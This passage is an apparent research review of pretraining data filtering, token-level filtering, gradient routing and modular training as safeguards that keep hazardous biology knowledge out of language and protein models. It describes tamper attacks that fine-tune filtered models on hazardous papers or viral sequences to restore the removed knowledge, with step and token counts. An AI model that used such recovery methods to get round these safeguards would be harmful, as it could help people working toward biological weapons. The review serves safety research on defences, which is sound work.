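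The table shows how the models scored before anyone tried to retrain them. The robust questions are the WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess from the options alone. In the hidden-options version, the model never sees the options together. Random guessing scores about 25% on the first three tests.

| Training data | Robust questions | Hidden options | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
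|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, and the weak filter lowered them by almost nothing. EleutherAI replaced the documents that the weak filter removed with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on a similar amount of science.

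However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology to begin with. EleutherAI stopped training the model once it passed 50% on the full biology test, to save compute for other runs. Strong open models now score around 80%, and these results don't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that strong.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried something similar at Anthropic and got a smaller effect. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, trained a medium-sized model from scratch, and compared it with one trained on the same number of unfiltered examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, school-level science,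 code and prose did not fall significantly.

That is a real difference, but a third of a small amount of knowledge is very little, and the unfiltered model did little better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filtering does little harm to other abilities than that it makes a capable model safe. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

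### What slips through, and what harmless science goes with it

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. When hazardous documents are rare, a filter can have very high recall but very low precision.

Suppose one document in every thousand is hazardous, so that a million documents include 1,000 hazardous ones. EleutherAI measured the recall of its keyword list at 98%, so the list would catch 980 of them and miss 20. But it flags 8.42% of all documents, or 84,200, and 83,220 of those would be harmless. The precision is:

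recall × share of documents that are hazardous ÷ share removed = 0.98 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0842 ≈ 1.2%

On EleutherAI's own test set, the same list had a precision of 44%. Over a third of the documents in that set were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web, so a flagged document was more likely to be hazardous.

A developer who wants to keep more science in the training data can raise the filter's cut-off so that it removes fewer documents. EleutherAI's weak filter removed a flagged document if the classifier scored it above roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. EleutherAI also trained a model with the cut-off at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the first phase. EleutherAI didn't report the recall of this second filter, so the second column below assumes 90%.

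| Per million documents | Keyword list alone | Keyword list and classifier, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 84,200 | 9,400 |
| Hazardous and removed | 980 | 900 |
| Hazardous and missed | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless and removed | 83,220 | 8,500 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 9.6% |

The selective filter loses about a tenth as much harmless text but lets through five times as many hazardous documents. EleutherAI's first phase of training used about 410 million documents. At that scale, the keyword list would miss around 8,200 hazardous documents. The selective filter, despite its 90% recall, would miss around 41,000, which is more than the 24,453 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget set. The missed documents would be scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and models need repetition to learn a fact, so the model might still learn little from them.

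The keyword list would remove about 34 million harmless documents, many from the fields closest to the hazard, such as immunology and vaccine research. EleutherAI was surprised that the models performed so well without this material, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is plausible for a general assistant, but less clear for a model that virologists would use, because tests of school and college biology don't measure what virologists would need.

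The 98% figure is probably too high for the web as a whole. The test set consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. It excluded hazardous web pages that used none of the keywords, so the figure doesn't reflect those misses.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble testing their filter on realistic documents. They compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what counts as harmful did best, scoring 0.96. Running it over a whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Adding Claude as a second step should have improved the filter, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. Claude had written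 the test documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too different from them.

### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous information doesn't always fill a whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

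Filtering whole documents works poorly when only a small part of a document is unwanted. For example, one of the documents Rathi and Radford used to train their classifier is a news story about indoor farming that mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to either keep the whole story, including the mention, or remove all of it. A token filter can remove a few words and keep the rest, so it can catch as much unwanted material while removing less of the other text.

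Rathi and Radford couldn't study weapons directly, because the models they could afford to train would have known too little about them. Instead, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which overlaps with medicine much as ordinary virology overlaps with hazardous virology. They tested two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. Masking leaves the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something from reading the medical words.

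Labelling billions of individual words is harder than labelling documents, especially since a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computers. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They marked a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring words that activated at least one, so the filter could remove "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute to run, and ran it over the whole training set.

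Researchers trained a series of models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently did less damage to performance in biology. The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, but only slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology. These models could still write medical words but rarely used them correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

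Token filtering also depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything it rates as even slightly suspicious, since a large model can often learn the lost harmless material from the remaining text. But Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

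They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse medical questions after medical content has been filtered from its pretraining data, which matters to a developer who wants both safeguards. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A token-filtered model can apparently recognize questions about a subject that was filtered from its pretraining data. It was worse at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer probably couldn't train it to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

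### How long a filtered model holds out

EleutherAI attacked its models by fine-tuning them on the forget set, the collection of papers that the WMDP questions were based on. This is about the best training material an attacker could have for that test. Each attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps, and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The longest earlier attack that EleutherAI compared with its own ran for 3,000 steps.

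All the models improved during the attack, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. The gap was only about eight to twelve points before the attack, which closed part of it. The score of a model protected only by circuit breaking soon returned to the unfiltered level. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

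Later papers' descriptions of this result are hard to reconcile. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the filtered models remained resistant even after 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that the attack takes "up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps", which makes it sound as if the attack had fully succeeded by then. In fact, 10,000 steps is where EleutherAI stopped, and the first description is closer to what it found, as long as "resistant" doesn't mean "unchanged". EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack, and it never expected filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

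EleutherAI reports its fine-tuning attacks at a single learning rate, so a different attack might have worked faster. It also thinks it likely that other kinds of tampering could get more hazardous knowledge out of its models.

Filtering also looks much less durable in studies that instead count how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers, using whichever learning rate worked fastest for the attacker, until each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest models, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took three times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. In a similar test by Glarou and Jaggi, a document-filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up after 100,000 tokens. That is roughly 16 papers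 of the length used in EleutherAI's attack, which averaged about 6,000 tokens each.

Three differences between the studies probably help explain why 16 papers could be enough in one when more than 24,000 were not enough in the other. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably learn much faster than the facts it needs to answer WMDP questions. Glarou and Jaggi also trained their models on far less text than EleutherAI did, so their attacker had a weaker unfiltered model to match. That attacker used the best learning rate available.

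EleutherAI's measure is more relevant to a developer who wants to argue that a model can't help build a weapon, since an attacker needs correct answers, not just fluent text. But the other results make it risky to quote 10,000 steps as a general figure for how long filtering's protection lasts.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a larger effect on the bigger ones. They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered one. For a document-filtered model of the same size, the fraction was about 1/30.

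But larger models also learn more from each example, so a larger gap isn't necessarily harder to close. Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed to close the gap, measured as a share of pretraining compute, fell as models grew. It fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage over unlearning increased with model size.

The table shows Glarou and Jaggi's absolute numbers for how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

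| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

As the models grew, document filtering became slightly easier to undo and token filtering became modestly harder to undo. The trend may depend on the subject and the kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that filtering was harder to undo in larger models when they were trained on protein sequences instead of text.

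The last column shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which uses documents that the filter removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of these documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to severely damage its other abilities. Here the damage was small, perhaps because ordinary training resumes right after each step and repairs it. The largest model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one, though it did somewhat worse on biology than with filtering alone.

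This made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. It is a promising result for a simple method, but two million tokens is only about 340 papers, which anyone seriously interested in the subject could collect.

All of these language models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful of documents in a prompt. They call for tests of filtering on models with well over seven billion parameters. Until someone runs them, the growing effect of filtering in small models is weak evidence about the models that developers worry about most.

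### Adding other safeguards to a filter

EleutherAI also applied circuit breaking to its filtered models, and the combination did better than either method alone. Filtering alone was fairly weak against prompts that included 16 sample questions with their answers, while models with both safeguards resisted these prompts well. They were also more resistant to attacks that altered the model's activations directly, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and circuit breaking reduced this weakness. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put hazardous documents in the prompt.

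EleutherAI also tried teaching the model false information in place of what the filter had removed. A model that had learned wrong facts about viruses might be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about them. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version swapped in wrong numbers, names and technical terms that would look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the contents with garbled school-level facts about cells. EleutherAI then added these documents to the last phase of training.

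Adding the false documents gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone. They seemed to slow the attacker down a little on multiple-choice questions, but they often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. Since the documents contained no correct advanced biology, EleutherAI suspects that they made the model more familiar with how biology is written and so better at guessing. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the false facts in one paper didn't match those in the next, and the model may never have formed a consistent set of wrong beliefs. A more careful attempt might do better.

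### How much protection this gives an open model

EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can easily continue to 10,000. EleutherAI argues that the main obstacle may be getting good training data, because an attacker would have to know which documents matter and collect them. This seems right for an attacker with little expertise. The argument is less reassuring when the documents are published papers, and the difficulty of finding data offers little protection against a government with its own weapons scientists.

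Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work at EleutherAI, wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have made filtering look too good. He now thinks it should have focused less on what filtering could achieve and more on why it isn't enough for open-weight models, whose users can fine-tune them or give them the missing documents. In 2025 he had thought the risk from supplying documents was minor, because someone who already had them could simply read them. He changed his mind partly because AI agents help him enormously with programming, even though he already knows how to program. A weapon-maker with the right papers might benefit in the same way. O'Brien wants developers of open models to put much more effort into methods that stop a model from learning hazardous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt.

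Despite his argument, filtering is still useful for an open model. It removes the easiest routes to hazardous knowledge, since neither a jailbreak nor a little harmless fine-tuning will bring out facts that the model never learned. But an inability argument also has to hold after the model's release, and a filter can't prevent someone from teaching the model the missing material.

Filtering is also inconvenient for developers whose customers have legitimate uses for the removed knowledge. Anthropic has called it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a vaccine laboratory gets the same gaps as everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could train the missing material back into a second version for approved users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. The company would then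 have to train and maintain a separate model for every combination of subjects it wanted to offer.

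## Can hazardous knowledge be kept in a part that is removed?

Gradient routing confines hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer later deletes. It is meant to avoid two weaknesses of filtering, which gives every customer the same gaps and still lets the model learn from whatever the filter misses.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

After a model processes a piece of training text, an algorithm works backwards from the model's error to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows how that weight should change to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that the developer chooses for each kind of text. A 1 lets an update through and a 0 blocks it. The whole network still processes the text, so the mask affects only which weights change afterwards.

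One way to remove knowledge is to add extra neurons to some of the network's layers, direct the updates from hazardous text into them during training, and delete those neurons at the end. A little more training on harmless text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

A toy network with three weights shows how this works. The part the developer keeps has one weight for cookery and one for virology, and the removable part has a second weight for virology. The network's prediction is the cookery weight for a cookery text and the sum of the two virology weights for a virology text. The right answer is always 10, and every weight starts at 0. After each text, the weights the network used move by half the error, unless the mask blocks them.

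| Text | Error | Cookery weight (kept) | Virology weight (kept) | Virology weight (removable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 10 | 0 → 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology, labelled hazardous | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Virology, labelled hazardous | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 → 7.5 |
| Virology, labelled hazardous | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 → 8.75 |
| Virology, not labelled | 1.25 | 5 | 0 → 0.625 | 8.75 → 9.375 |

Nobody labelled the last text as hazardous, so the mask blocked nothing. But the removable weight had already brought the network close to the right answer, so there was little error left to correct, and the kept virology weight rose to only 0.625. After the developer deletes the removable weight, that is all the virology left. If a filter had missed the same text, a network with no removable part would have trained on it with an error of 10, and its virology weight would have risen to 5.

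But if the unlabelled text had come first, both virology weights would have moved to 5, and half of the answer would have remained after the deletion.

### Why unlabelled text may settle in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that training on the labelled text first builds useful features in the removable part. The network then uses those features on related unlabelled text, which reduces its errors there, so training doesn't build the same features elsewhere.

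They found signs of this in a model with 303 million parameters. They confined the updates for a single word, "California", to one position in the model's activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", whose updates they had not confined.

If absorption occurs, gradient routing should tolerate labelling errors better than filtering does. One experiment tested this by training small models on children's stories and trying to remove what they learned from stories that mentioned trees or forests. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. The models also got worse at the other stories. When every label was correct, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

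Deletion was less precise in a larger test on virology. The researchers routed just 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology papers. After repair training and a short attempt to restore the virology knowledge, the model's error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology papers and 0.03 above it on web text. This suggests that the model did lose some virology knowledge.

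### What it costs on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The earlier version stopped the error signal from passing through the masked parts of the network, which disrupted training elsewhere and still let some hazardous updates through. The new version lets the signal pass and blocks only the changes to the kept weights. It also switches off the removable part while the model trains on text confidently labelled harmless, so the model learns to work without it.

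They first measured how much knowledge leaks into the kept weights. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The resulting model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. With a filter, this leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

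The evidence that absorption explains this is mixed. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights much more than English text did, as the theory predicts. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the kept weights. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Spanish is also easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. In a harder test, researchers used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters, and tried to remove biology while keeping related subjects. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each reduced model. The figure should be high for biology and low for everything else.

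| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Gradient routing removed the most biology knowledge and damaged knowledge of related subjects much less than the stricter filter did. It used about 5% of the training compute (the paper also gives 6%), which would be expensive for a leading model. The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general articles.

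Retraining restored the gradient-routed model's biology knowledge in 350 steps. The model trained with the stricter filter also took 350 steps, the one with the weaker filter took 325, and the one treated with RMU took only 50. Among models with equal general knowledge, however, the gradient-routed model at first relearned faster than the one with the weaker filter, so some of its biology knowledge was probably easier to recover than the final step count indicates.

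These results make a reasonable case for gradient routing where labels are poor, although a developer could instead filter more aggressively, as Rathi and Radford did. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules alongside the main network in every layer. The main experiment used four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

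When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module both run. The module always updates, but the main network updates only half the time. On general text, the main network always updates, and a randomly chosen module also runs a fifth of the time so that the main network works with or without one. Deleting a module should then remove the model's knowledge of that module's subject and little else.

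The partial updates to the main network are a compromise. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that more frequent updates made the model better at the special subjects but left more of that knowledge in the model after deletion.

Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. A score of 1 means that the model performs as well as the fully trained ordinary model. On the children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the subjects it kept and 0.77 on those it lost, almost the same as filtering. The second score is fairly high because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary English. The effect of removing a subject was still easy to see in the model's writing. Given the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside, the model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without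 the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

In models with 800 million parameters trained on real scientific text, GRAM again came close to matching filtering. In sample sentences, deleting a module mainly hurt the prediction of specialist words such as "fission" and had almost no effect on ordinary words. The researchers then tried a small attack, retraining the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, or roughly 85 scientific papers. Encouragingly, GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the retraining mostly reversed the effect of a conventional unlearning method.

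GRAM most clearly outperformed filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The researchers had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual size to get this result, so a developer may need to know roughly how good the labels are before choosing a design.

They also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge.

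Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens, which were a smaller share of the original training data for larger models. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

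A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called an adapter for each removed subject. Like filtering, this method did badly when half the labels were missing. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters also interfered with one another when several were switched on together.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

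All of these methods have to start before or during pretraining. A developer with a finished model could instead use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student that imitates an unlearned model also picks up the knowledge that unlearning suppressed.

They first trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the first to imitate the second until the two models' predictions were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster. But a network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

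The first model could match its teacher by suppressing its knowledge of Korean without removing it from the weights. The new network started with no knowledge of Korean and could learn little of it from its teacher's predictions.

A developer normally has no perfectly ignorant teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers instead. Distilling these into new networks made the unlearning much harder to reverse, and in some cases the students relearned about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The result depended partly on the teacher. Distillation helped less with one model whose addition and subtraction RMU had damaged while removing its multiplication and division.

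Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting it recover by imitating its undamaged self. They changed each weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.8, the noise is 0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old network remains. A higher α made the knowledge harder to restore, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the data.

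Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters, and in the language experiment half of the training text was in the language to be removed. The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The method made two kinds of unlearning more resistant to retraining on WMDP material, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown the full benefit on a large model. The method is most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a model to make it cheaper to run, because they would only need to add an unlearning step first.

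### One training run, two versions of the model

With gradient routing, a developer can save a copy of the model before deleting the removable part. One training run then produces a full model for vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, and a reduced one for everyone else.

However, the full model may not be very good at the hazardous subject. In Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia experiment, the removable part made up less than 4% of each layer and had to learn nearly all the biology by itself. Before the deletion, the full model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. When the researchers enlarged the removable part and let biology articles update some shared weights, the difference shrank to 30%, but deletion then removed slightly less biology than filtering would have.

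GRAM did better on this trade-off, perhaps because its main network also learns from some of the hazardous text. With its virology module switched on, the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.98 on virology, close to an ordinary model's score. Its four modules can be switched on or off in any combination, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. A developer can also run a module at partial strength, which gives the user only some of the ability.

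For a closed model, the company could keep one copy and switch on the modules each customer is allowed to use. For an open-weight model, it would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

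Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it is "not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues expect it to make training a leading model much more complex. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a base model into an assistant would weaken the separation between modules. They doubt that any method could cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that depends on the same knowledge.

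Even if the separation were perfect, an inability argument would cover only the reduced version. The company would still have to vet the full version's users and protect its weights from theft, and it would need another reason to think the full version was not misaligned.

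## Has filtering held up in released models?

Most of the filtering experiments described so far used models that researchers built to study filtering. Some developers have also filtered the training data of models they released, and outsiders have tried to undo the effect. Much of the evidence comes from biology, where filtering is the usual safeguard for open models.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

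Biological language models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. DNA is a string built from four chemical letters, and a protein is a string built from 20 common amino acids. The model learns to predict parts of a sequence from the parts around them, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Scientists use it to estimate what a mutation will do or to design new sequences. These models can't teach a novice to work in a laboratory. The worry is that a skilled person could use one to design a virus that spreads more easily or escapes immunity.

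*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes how two developers filtered their training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and any sequence on the US list of select agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

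Both filters had an effect. Evo 2 is worse at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses than the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. But viruses use the same genetic code and amino acids as other organisms, so a model can learn something about them without training on viral data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a filtered model, where common techniques can recover it.

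### Retraining Evo 2

Black and colleagues tested how easily someone could teach Evo 2 about the viruses missing from its training data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans and kept another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 viruses that infect bacteria.

They measured perplexity, which is how unsure the model is about the next letter. There are four possible letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and complete certainty gives 1. The table shows the median for each version.

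| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 viruses used for fine-tuning | The 12 unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses that infect humans | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did little better than guessing on these viruses. Fine-tuning greatly improved its performance on viruses covered in the fine-tuning data but only slightly on unseen ones, where the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

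In a second test, closer to what an attacker would want, the models had to predict which mutations in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would help it escape antibodies. None of them had seen this virus. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing would score 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than that. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, so a little of what it had learned carried over to a new virus. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8, so it would be a better choice for anyone trying to predict immune escape.

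The experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. To save computing power, Black and colleagues cut the length of DNA that Evo 2 can read at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model. They also tested only its predictions, not the sequences it can write. Nobody outside the project has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

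### The same protein model with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, solved the comparison problem by training both filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They published their study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in October 2026. Their models use the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 50 million protein sequences. The researchers made four filtered versions of it, with each broader filter removing everything the narrower ones removed.

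| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They trained models with all four filters at every size except the largest, where they used only the two widest. They also defined two narrower groups, one for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens and one for influenza A, and used them only for testing.

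One of the tests was to predict the effect of mutations. For each mutation, the researchers hide one amino acid and compare the probabilities the model gives to the replacement and to the original:

score = log(probability of the replacement) − log(probability of the original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the replacement 4%, the score is log(0.04) − log(0.40), or about −2.3. A low score suggests the mutation would harm the protein. The researchers rank many mutations by score and check how well the ranking agrees with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

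Filtering did more damage to this ability in larger models. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while that of the model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Small models did too poorly on viral mutations for the filter to make a clear difference, and the loss was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes.

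The other tests showed a similar pattern. Filtering made models worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. It also made models with at least 150 million parameters worse at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. Filtering lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 2.8 percentage points but raised its score on non-viral proteins by 0.6 points.

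This is good evidence that filtering can be selective. Rathi and Radford had found a growing effect in text models, and seeing it in a different kind of data is reassuring. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for 150,000 steps rather than the original ESM-2's 500,000. They think longer training would have widened the gap, because it was still growing when they stopped.

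Filtering also affected some viruses much more than others, which the average doesn't show. It mostly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered model predicted best. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in filling in amino acids, among families with enough test sequences. On the mutation test, the score for the family that includes influenza hardly changed, dropping by an average of 0.018 over nine sets of measurements, so the overall average is of little use to a developer worried about pandemic influenza. A filter can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 is fairly weak on viruses compared with other protein models.

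Removing more data helped, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and caused about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions of viral proteins. The widest filter still did almost no harm elsewhere, so a developer of a general protein model has little reason to prefer the narrowest. A vaccine designer would prefer the narrowest because their work depends on accurate predictions of viral proteins.

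### What it costs to put the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins. Every model's average score on the mutation tests caught up with that of an unfiltered model of the same size within about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the amount used in pretraining. Performance on some individual tests did not recover completely.

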